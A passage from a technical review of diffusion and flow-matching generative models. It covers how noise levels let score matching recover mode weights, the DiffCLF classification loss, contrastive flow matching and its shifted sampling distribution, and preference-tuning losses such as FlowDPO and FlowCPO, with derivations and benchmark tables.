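| ±5 (no noise) | 0.000008 |
| ±3 | 0.014 |
| ±2 | 0.11 |
| ±1 | 0.22 |
| ±0.5 | 0.11 |

When the centres have moved to ±1, the same error in the weights adds about 27,000 times as much to the score matching loss as it did without noise. A diffusion model that has learned the score functions at this noise level will send the right share of its samples toward each mode. At lower noise levels, the samples have already settled near one mode or the other, so the score functions there only need to refine them.

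An identity in *Density Estimation in Infinite Dimensional Exponential Families* (2013) makes the argument more precise. If we add Gaussian noise of variance t to both distributions, without shrinking them, the KL divergence between the original distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \frac12\int_0^\infty \mathrm{FD}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\,dt.$$

Together, the Fisher divergences at all noise levels therefore contain everything maximum likelihood would measure. In the example, about 93% of the 0.34 nats comes from noise with a standard deviation above 2.3, and less than 1% comes from noise with a standard deviation below 1.3.

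Adding noise to data can only destroy information, and by the time the centres are at ±1, the KL divergence has fallen from 0.34 to 0.18 nats. But the score function at that noise level can contain more information about the weights than the original score function did, as Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. They prove that, under suitable conditions, an estimator with an imprecise copy of the noisy score function can recover the weights more accurately than any estimator with a similarly imprecise copy of the original.

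They also define a sensitivity index, which measures how much the loss, averaged over noise levels, rises when the weight is wrong:

$$L(\gamma^*) = \inf_{\gamma}\frac{\ell(\gamma,\gamma^*)}{(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2}.$$

Here γ* is the true weight, γ is the model's weight and ℓ is the Fisher divergence between the two mixtures, averaged over noise levels that each count differently. The squared error in the weight is at most ℓ divided by the index. For two Gaussians with identity covariance, Dennehy and colleagues prove a lower limit on the index that holds in any number of dimensions. When the centres are nine standard deviations apart, they estimate numerically that the index is at least 0.37 (a figure caption gives 0.27). With an index of 0.37 and ℓ at 0.001, the error in the weight would be at most about 0.05.

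The index depends on the noise schedule, which determines how much time the process spends at each level. If it passes quickly through the levels where the modes overlap, those levels count for little in the average. Dennehy and colleagues tested this on compressed representations of handwritten digits, 40% of them ones and the rest eights. With an ordinary schedule and 100 sampling steps, the relative error in the generated share of ones was at most 1%. With a schedule that reduced the index tenfold, the error was 31%, which would turn a share of 40% into about 28% or 52%, but the digits looked about as good. In another test, the error in the weights grew even with the exact score functions, because the model took too few steps through the important levels. Methods that speed up generation by taking fewer steps could therefore change the proportions of a model's output without making any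 single image look worse.

The noise must also go high enough. Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer (2026), in *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation*, study two Gaussians with known centres and an unknown weight. Their error bound for plain score matching gets worse as the centres move apart, but the bound for the diffusion version doesn't if training continues to a high enough noise level. The distance between modes at ±50, for instance, would have to shrink to 2% of its original value before they overlapped as much as modes at ±1. In their plots against the weight, the plain score matching loss is nearly flat, while the diffusion loss has a clear minimum like that of maximum likelihood.

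A single high noise level isn't enough either. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) considers data from two regression lines with opposite slopes, where both the slope and the weights are unknown. At any fixed noise level, the gradient for the weights approaches zero as the true lines move apart. At very high noise, the loss depends only on the average of the two lines. In the earlier example, modes at ±5 with weights 0.3 and 0.7 would look the same as modes at ±10 with weights 0.4 and 0.6, since both mixtures have a mean of 2. But Luo and Hashemi prove that score matching is as precise as maximum likelihood in the limit of large samples if the loss covers the whole range of noise levels and the signal left at the highest level shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

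Most of these guarantees concern models with only a few parameters that can represent the true distribution exactly. The sensitivity index is also hard to use as an advance check on real images, because computing it requires the true weights and score functions. A developer can check the result more directly by classifying the generated images and counting how many fall into each group.

### DiffCLF: classifying samples by noise level

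Correct proportions in the samples don't guarantee a correct density. Some developers train a network to output an energy at each noise level and differentiate that energy to get the score. The sampling process can then split samples correctly between modes at high noise, while the energies at the lowest noise level still have an arbitrary offset between the modes, because the loss at that level hardly depends on the offset.

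OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, add a second loss to correct these offsets. Their method, DiffCLF, draws N noise levels at random and trains the model to tell which level a noisy sample came from. Let $p^\theta_t(y) = \exp(F_t - U_t(y))$, where $U_t$ is the energy at level t and $F_t$ is a learned number for that level. The loss is

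$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{t_i}}\left[\log\frac{p^\theta_{t_i}(y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p^\theta_{t_j}(y)}\right].$$

This is a form of noise-contrastive estimation in which each noise level serves as the noise distribution for the others. The loss uses the energies themselves instead of their slopes, so the weights affect it in regions where the data are dense. For simplicity, suppose one level is the clean data from the example and the other is a single Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5. A point at −5 then comes from the clean data with probability 71%, and a point at 5 with probability 85%. A model with the weights swapped would reverse these percentages, raising its average loss at those points by 0.05 to 0.06 nats per sample.

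Classification alone doesn't determine the distributions. If we multiply the model's density at every noise level by the same positive function c(y), the loss doesn't change because c(y) cancels from the fraction above. Infinitely many sets of energies therefore minimize the loss.

The joint loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSM}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}$, has only one minimizer. Score matching requires the slope of log c(y) to be zero, so c must be a constant, which normalization removes. This holds even in the empty gap between the modes, where the clean data don't constrain c, because the same c applies to every noise level and many samples fall in the gap at higher levels. Score matching fixes the weights at the levels where the modes overlap, and classification transfers those weights to the levels where the modes are separate.

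The spacing between levels matters. OuYang and colleagues prove that, as two levels approach each other, the classification loss turns into a loss on how the log-density changes with time, which again cannot detect errors in the modes' weights. They show that several earlier remedies, which penalize violations of the equation governing this change, have the same weakness. Levels that are very far apart would bring back NCE's problem with easy negatives. Drawing the levels at random from the whole range gives both close and distant pairs.

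The first test used a mixture of 40 Gaussians. The last column measures how far the generated samples are from real ones, and lower is better in all three result columns.

| Dimensions | Training | Classification loss | Fisher divergence | Sample discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Score matching alone | 9.19 | 4.09 | 0.99 |
| 8 | DiffCLF | 4.41 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 128 | Score matching alone | 383.53 | 6.78 | 1.99 |
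| 128 | DiffCLF | 4.40 | 6.91 | 3.54 |

The difference in classification loss is large partly because DiffCLF trains on that loss. In 128 dimensions, its samples were somewhat worse than those from score matching alone, so the extra loss may reduce sample quality in high dimensions.

Tests that use the energies are better evidence. OuYang and colleagues estimated how much the free energy of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, differs between a vacuum and a solvent. An existing training loss gave 27.30 and adding classification gave 29.02, compared with a reference value of 29.43. The joint loss also worked better than score matching alone when they combined two models in toy problems, mainly because it preserved the proportions of separate regions. In simulations of molecules with the learned energies, it performed about as well as a method that penalizes violations of the time equation,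 and it trained 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. With two noise levels, classification needs only one more evaluation of the network than score matching alone. They didn't test DiffCLF on large image models or on text.

### Which uses need correct energies

If the goal is only to generate images, a diffusion model needs accurate score functions at all noise levels and a schedule that spends enough time where the modes overlap. Denoising a given image requires even less because the image already lies near one mode, and Wenliang and Kanagawa name it as a use that blindness may not harm. The same goes for finding the density peak closest to a starting point.

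Correct energies matter when a method compares outcomes in different modes. A sampler that proposes jumps between modes accepts or rejects each jump according to the ratio of the two densities. With the swapped weights from the example, the sampler would spend 70% of its time in the mode that should get 30%. Estimates of free-energy differences also depend on such ratios, as do methods that reweight a model's samples to match a known physical distribution. The product of two models, which favours outcomes with high probability under both, depends on them too.

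None of these uses requires the normalizing constant itself. OuYang and colleagues point out that the methods work with unnormalized energies because a constant shared by all outcomes cancels. The constants do not cancel when a developer mixes two separately trained models. If the first model's unnormalized densities sum to Z and the second's to 4Z, adding them gives the first model 20% of the mixture and the second 80%, instead of equal shares. Noise levels can also help fix this, because both models should match the same known Gaussian at the highest level. Classification can use that Gaussian's exact density to put both models' energies on a common scale.

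## Contrastive flow matching and the distribution it samples

Flow matching, the method behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, trains a network to predict velocities instead of score functions. Its loss contains no normalizing constant, yet the trained model samples from a normalized distribution. A contrastive version of the loss produces images that do better on evaluation metrics, but it changes the distribution the model samples from.

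### From noise to data along a velocity field

Training starts by mixing an image x with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon .$$

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from the noise to the image, with velocity x − ε. A network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2 .$$

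Many combinations of image and noise give the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average velocity, $u(x_t,t) = \mathbb{E}[x-\varepsilon\mid x_t]$. To generate an image, the sampler draws noise and follows the ordinary differential equation (ODE) $dx/dt = v_\theta(x,t)$ from t = 0 to t = 1. If the network has learned u exactly, the sampler's points have the same distribution as the mixtures at every t, so at t = 1 they follow the data distribution.

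The flow carries each noise point to exactly one final point, so the total probability stays one even if the velocities are wrong. A developer can compute an image's density by tracing it back to the noise and adding up how much the flow stretched or compressed space. *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (2026) notes that this calculation is accurate but usually takes too much computation for training.

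Like diffusion models, flow models can recover the weights of separate modes because they also train at high noise levels.

### Subtracting an unrelated velocity

Many image models also receive a class label c, such as a dog breed. Stoica, Ramanujan and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Flow Matching*, argue that such models learn similar velocities for similar classes and therefore generate images that resemble an average. Their loss rewards the network for predicting something different from the velocity of an unrelated sample:

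$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2 - \lambda\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\tilde x-\tilde\varepsilon)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The negative image $\tilde x$ comes from the same training batch and may belong to any class, and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the noise sampled for that image. The extra term adds almost no computation.

The table shows results at 256 by 256 pixels on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Recall is again the share of real samples near generated ones. REPA is a separate technique that aligns the model's internal features with those of a pretrained vision network.

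| Model | FID, ordinary | FID, contrastive | Recall, ordinary | Recall, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B/2 | 42.28 | 33.39 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 20.01 | 16.32 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| SiT-B/2 with REPA | 27.33 | 20.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 11.14 | 7.29 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

All these models used λ = 0.05. For the last model, λ = 0.01 gave an FID of 9.93 and λ = 0.15 gave 19.21, far worse than ordinary training. Contrastive training reached the baseline's FID with a ninth of the training iterations, and its 50-step samples were better than the baseline's 250-step samples. On a text-to-image task, it lowered FID from 24 to 19.

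Stoica and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classes of points in the plane that overlap by about half. Ordinary flow matching generates many points in the overlap, which they call ambiguous, and the contrastive version generates fewer. But if half of each class lies in the overlap, a correct model should generate points there. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that modelling the distribution imperfectly might give better images.

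### The velocity that minimizes the loss

Fix a mixture $x_t$ and a class, and write v for the network's prediction there. The negative image and its noise are independent of the mixture, and the noise averages zero, so the average negative velocity is m, the mean of all the data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$2(v-u) - 2\lambda(v-m) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v^* = \frac{u-\lambda m}{1-\lambda} = u + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(u-m).$$

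This requires λ < 1, since otherwise the loss has no minimum. Stoica and colleagues derive the same formula and write m as the mean of all training trajectories.

At the optimum, the negatives matter only through their mean. The loss subtracts the same constant vector for every class, at every point and noise level, so the subtraction can't help the network learn which features distinguish a husky from a wolf. A developer could apply the formula to an ordinary flow model while sampling, without any contrastive training. Comparing that model with a contrastively trained one would show how much of the improvement comes from the changed velocity and how much from the training itself.

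### The distribution that this velocity samples

Stoica and colleagues give the velocity but not the resulting distribution. The following calculation finds it for a class of one-dimensional "images" that follow a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. The mixtures at time t then have mean tμ and standard deviation $\sigma_t = \sqrt{t^2s^2+(1-t)^2}$, and the correct velocity is

$$u(x,t) = \mu + \frac{\sigma_t'}{\sigma_t}\,(x-t\mu),$$

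where $\sigma_t'$ is the derivative of $\sigma_t$ with respect to time. Let δ be the distance between two points that follow the contrastive velocity. The constant m drops out of their difference, leaving

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\frac{\sigma_t'}{\sigma_t}\,\delta .$$

Since $\sigma_t$ goes from 1 to s, every distance is multiplied by $s^{1/(1-\lambda)}$. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the samples have a standard deviation of $s^{1/(1-\lambda)}$ instead of s. For s = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, their standard deviation is 0.482.

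The relative change is larger for narrower classes. A spread of 0.1 shrinks by 11%, to 0.089. A class as wide as the noise keeps its spread, and a wider one expands, for example from 2 to 2.07. In a real image model, the directions in which a class varies least would therefore lose the largest share of their variation.

The class mean moves as well. Solving the ODE for the mean gives

$$\mu^* = \mu + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(\mu-m)\int_0^1\left(\frac{s}{\sigma_t}\right)^{\!1/(1-\lambda)}dt .$$

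The integral is about 0.86 for s = 0.5, so the class mean ends up 4.5% farther from m.

If a class contains several kinds of image, their proportions can change too. Suppose half of a class lies one unit from m and the other half three units away in the same direction, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The contrastive velocity pushes points away from m before they settle near either half. To first order, the farther half gets about 53% of the samples.

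The exact numbers depend on the sampler. The scores above come from a sampler that adds noise at every step and corrects for it with the score function, computed from the velocity. With the contrastive velocity and very small steps, that sampler changes the spread from 0.5 to about 0.492 instead of 0.482, while the mean moves slightly more, by about 5%.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most image generators already push samples away from the average with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the sampler runs the network once with the class label and once without it, then extrapolates from the second prediction past the first:

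$$v = u_c + g\,(u_c - u_\varnothing).$$

Here g is the guidance strength, $u_c$ is the velocity for the class and $u_\varnothing$ is the velocity for all images together. The contrastive minimizer has the same form, with m in place of $u_\varnothing$ and a strength of λ/(1−λ), or about 0.053. This is much weaker than the 0.75 that Stoica and colleagues found best for their strongest ordinary model.

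Guidance subtracts the unconditional velocity at the same point, so it amplifies only what the label adds. If the dataset had a single class, $u_c$ and $u_\varnothing$ would be equal and guidance would do nothing. Contrastive flow matching would still narrow that class if its spread were less than 1, the spread of the noise. When all the images together follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $S$, guidance changes a class's spread from $s$ to $s\,(s/S)^g$, so it narrows classes narrower than the dataset as a whole.

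Contrastive flow matching runs the network once per step, so sampling takes half as much compute as it does with guidance. Combined with guidance, it improved the best FID only from 2.09 to 1.97. Stoica and colleagues combined the two with a corrected formula that scales the guided velocity by 1 − λ and adds λm back. If we substitute the minimizers into this formula, every λ cancels and ordinary guidance remains. The improvement in FID must therefore come from the steps at which they switched guidance off, different guidance settings, or networks that hadn't reached their optimum.

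### What image scores can reveal

FID compares the mean and covariance of features that a classifier network extracts from real and generated images. With enough samples, a perfect model of the training data would have an FID of zero against that data. The contrastive minimizer samples from a different distribution, so its FID would generally be above zero. An improvement in FID is therefore evidence that the extra term offsets errors in an imperfect model.

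Suppose an undertrained model gives a class a spread of 0.52 when the correct value is 0.5. Raising 0.52 to the power 1/0.95 gives 0.502, which is closer to correct. The same power would make a model with the correct spread worse. This might explain why moderate values of λ help and large ones hurt, and suggests that the best λ should shrink as models improve.

FID can also miss the shift altogether because it pools all the classes. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the class means have a standard deviation of 0.437 around m, and each class has a spread of 0.5. At λ = 0.05, every class gets narrower and moves away from m, but these changes cancel in the pooled variance, and the pooled mean stays at m. FID computed on this single dimension would be zero, even though the model samples every class incorrectly.

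Recall responds more directly to lost variety, but when a class is 4% narrower, almost every real image may still have a generated one nearby. Measuring the spread of features within each class would be more sensitive, and the likelihood of held-out images is another option. In the Gaussian example, narrowing alone lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.0014 nats per dimension. The ImageNet models work on compressed images of 4,096 numbers, and if all of these behaved like the example, the log-likelihood would fall by about 5.6 nats per image.

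### Condition contrastive alignment

Some image generators produce an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, fine-tune such models to match the distribution that guidance aims at:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p(x\mid c)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{g}.$$

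(Guidance itself doesn't sample exactly this distribution. It changes the scores of one token at a time, and each softmax divides by a constant that depends on the tokens so far.)

Their method, condition contrastive alignment (CCA), uses the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation. The positives are images with their own labels, and the negatives are images with labels shuffled within the batch. With $p_\phi$ for the pretrained model, the loss is

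$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_\phi(x\mid c)}\right) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c')}{p_\phi(x\mid c')}\right),$$

where c′ is the wrong label. In theory β should equal 1/g. The optimum of an unrestricted classifier is

$$\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_\phi(x\mid c)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)} - \log\lambda .$$

The main derivation omits Z(c). An appendix restores it and shows that a separate weight for each class, $\lambda_c = Z(c)^{\beta}$, would give the exact target. Chen, Su and colleagues consider Z(c) too hard to estimate, so they tune a single λ for each model.

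For ImageNet, we can work out roughly what λ should be. If the 1,000 classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives $p(x\mid c)/p(x) = 1000\,p(c\mid x)$, so the optimum becomes

$$p_\theta(x\mid c) = p_\phi(x\mid c)\left[\frac{1000\,p(c\mid x)}{\lambda}\right]^{1/\beta}.$$

In the main experiments β is 0.02, so the exponent is 50. With λ = 1,000, an image that certainly belongs to its class keeps its probability, and one that belongs with 90% certainty keeps about 0.5% of its probability. With λ = 300, the certain image would have to become about 10²⁶ times as probable, which no normalized model can achieve for typical images. The tuned values of λ ranged from 50 to 1,000, so most models could only reach a compromise. This may be why Chen, Su and colleagues found that β, which should set the guidance strength, had less predictable effects than λ.

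One pass through the training data, which took about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, still improved the FID of LlamaGen-L from 19.0 to 3.4 without guidance at sampling time. But recall fell from 0.67 to 0.52, so the generated images covered much less of the variety in real images. For VAR-d30, a larger model from another family, FID improved from 5.25 to 2.54 while recall fell from 0.62 to 0.56, so the loss of variety is not visible from FID alone.

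DPO on the same matched and mismatched pairs raised LlamaGen-L's FID to 61.7. For a smaller VAR model, it raised FID from 6.2 to 7.5 and lowered recall from 0.62 to 0.34. Chen, Su and colleagues attribute these results to the falling likelihood of the correctly labelled images. DPO's derivation also doesn't fit this setting, because each pair shows one image under two labels, which act as different prompts with separate normalizing constants. These constants may still be similar if the classes are balanced.

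### Negatives made from the correct velocity

Hong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeCoR*, keep the contrastive loss for flow models but create each negative by altering the correct velocity. Their default is to shuffle the four channels of the compressed image, so that every channel receives another channel's values. With K negatives per sample, the minimizer is

$$v^* = \frac{u-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar v_k}{1-\lambda K},$$

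where $\bar v_k$ is the average of the k-th negative at that point and λK must be below 1. If the average negative equals the correct velocity, the terms cancel and the minimizer is u, as in ordinary flow matching.

This lets us test whether the benefit depends on changing the minimizer. Hong and colleagues tried six alterations with a small model, SiT-S/2. The middle column follows from how each alteration works.

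| Alteration of the velocity | Does it change the average? | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary flow matching) | – | 64.26 |
| Adding Gaussian noise | No | 65.07 |
| Colour jitter | Hardly | 64.69 |
| Cutting in part of another sample | Yes | 59.62 |
| Cropping and resizing | Yes | 59.43 |
| Blurring | Yes | 58.73 |
| Shuffling channels | Yes | 55.13 |

The four alterations that change the average all helped, and the two that leave it almost unchanged didn't. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to geometric changes being more informative than changes in appearance, but blurring changes appearance and it also helped. An explanation based on the minimizer fits the results better, which suggests that the gains come from sampling a different distribution rather than from estimating the original one more accurately.

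For channel shuffling, the formula leaves the average over the four channels unchanged and makes the differences between them 7% larger at λ = 0.05. These larger differences could produce stronger colours, which Hong and colleagues observe in some of their examples.

They also tested a deterministic sampler, which solves the ODE directly. With this sampler, SiT-XL/2's FID improved from 18.59 to 16.55, about half the earlier improvement from 20.01 to 15.56. Recall fell from 0.64 to 0.62, and a version of FID that is more sensitive to spatial layout worsened from 5.30 to 7.21. The two middle-sized models showed the same pattern, while the smallest kept its recall and improved on both versions of FID.

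With the noisy sampler, by contrast, the spatial score of SiT-XL/2 improved from 8.45 to 4.70. The altered velocity may therefore help partly by compensating for numerical errors in a 50-step noisy sampler. A text-to-image test supports this interpretation. The contrastive loss of Stoica and colleagues lowered FID from 9.87 to 6.64 with the noisy sampler and no guidance, but raised it slightly, from 5.03 to 5.16, with the deterministic sampler and guidance.

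Contrastive training can also act on the network's internal features instead of the velocity, as Zeng and Yan (2025) show in *Flow Matching in the Low-Noise Regime*. When the mixture is almost clean, tiny differences in the input correspond to large differences in the target velocity, which makes the velocity hard to learn. At those noise levels, they replace the velocity loss with one that aligns the features of nearly clean and moderately noisy versions of the same image. They keep ordinary flow matching at higher noise levels, so their loss doesn't shift the velocity there.

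### Preference losses without a likelihood

DPO's log-ratios require the probability of each image, which is slow to compute for a flow model. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares several preference methods for diffusion and flow models. The methods differ in what they use instead of the likelihood ratio.

| Method | Training images | Substitute for the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
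| Diffusion-DPO | Fixed pairs | Reduction in denoising error relative to the reference model |
| FlowDPO | Fixed pairs | Reduction in velocity error relative to the reference model |
| FlowGRPO | Current model's samples | Probabilities of the steps of a randomized sampler |
| AWM | Current model's samples | Reduction in velocity error relative to a frozen copy of the current model |
| RAM | Current model's samples | As in AWM, with an added penalty for leaving the reference velocity |
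| DiffusionNFT | Recent model's samples | None; two velocity regressions weighted by reward |
| FlowCPO | Fixed pairs | None; two velocity regressions |

FlowDPO uses the change in squared velocity error at a random noise level,

$$\Delta(x) = \big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2 - \big\|v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)-(x-\varepsilon)\big\|^2,$$

and minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta(x_l)-\Delta(x_w)]\big)$, where $x_w$ is the preferred image, $x_l$ is the rejected one and κ sets the scale. Han and colleagues call its connection with DPO heuristic. They write the negative log-likelihood of an image as its weighted velocity error plus other terms, and FlowDPO drops terms that depend on the model.

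The most important of these terms vanishes if the weight is t/(1−t) and the network's velocity is the correct one for some distribution of images. *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* calls flow matching with this weight "score-calibrated", as opposed to the ordinary loss with equal weights. During preference training, the network's velocity need not be correct for any distribution, so FlowDPO can widen the gap in velocity errors without widening the likelihood gap by a corresponding amount.

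Like DPO, FlowDPO ignores the common level of the two velocity errors, so its loss can fall even when both rise, as long as the rejected image's error rises faster. Without the logistic function and the reference model, the loss is the preferred image's error minus the rejected image's error, and it can fall without limit.

FlowCPO adds two squared errors instead, so its loss can't fall below zero. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be a running average of the network as it trains. The loss is

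$$\big\|(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta-(x_w-\varepsilon)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta-(x_l-\varepsilon)\big\|^2,$$

with the first error computed at the preferred image's mixture and the second at the rejected image's. If the network moves away from $v_{\text{old}}$ in some direction, the second mixture of velocities moves the opposite way. Fitting that mixture to rejected images therefore pushes the network itself away from them.

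Han and colleagues point out that a loss bounded below doesn't guarantee stable training, and a calculation at pure noise shows one reason. There, both kinds of image give the same distribution of mixtures. Writing $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the average velocities toward preferred and rejected images, the minimizer at the default λ = 1 satisfies

$$v_\theta - v_{\text{old}} = \frac{u_w-u_l}{2\beta}.$$

The right side doesn't shrink as training proceeds. Whenever $v_{\text{old}}$ reaches the minimizer, the minimizer shifts by the same amount again, so a flexible enough network never converges. With λ < 1 it would converge to $(u_w-\lambda u_l)/(1-\lambda)$, which is the contrastive minimizer with rejected images as the negatives. Han and colleagues train for at most 2,000 steps and keep the checkpoint with the best validation score.

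The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one set, the model generated 16 images per prompt, and a reward function picked the best and worst. The other set used a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs of images from other models. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains only on the preferred images. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects, the text score measures how well the model writes words in images, and HPS v2.1 is a reward model for human preferences. All scores use the same guidance setting, with a FlowCPO β of 0.5 for the model's own images and 1 for the public dataset.

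| Test and training images | Before training | RFT | FlowDPO | FlowCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, own images | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Text, own images | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, other models' images | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Text, other models' images | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| HPS v2.1, other models' images | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.295 |

The first two rows come from separate models, each trained for the ability tested. Han and colleagues also trained models on self-generated images with a general preference reward, then tested them on measures outside that reward. FlowDPO improved all three preference scores in the reward, but its score on GenEval, which tests whether a model draws the requested objects, fell from 0.59 to 0.39. The preference scores alone would not have shown this decline. RFT and FlowCPO raised GenEval to 0.69 and 0.65.
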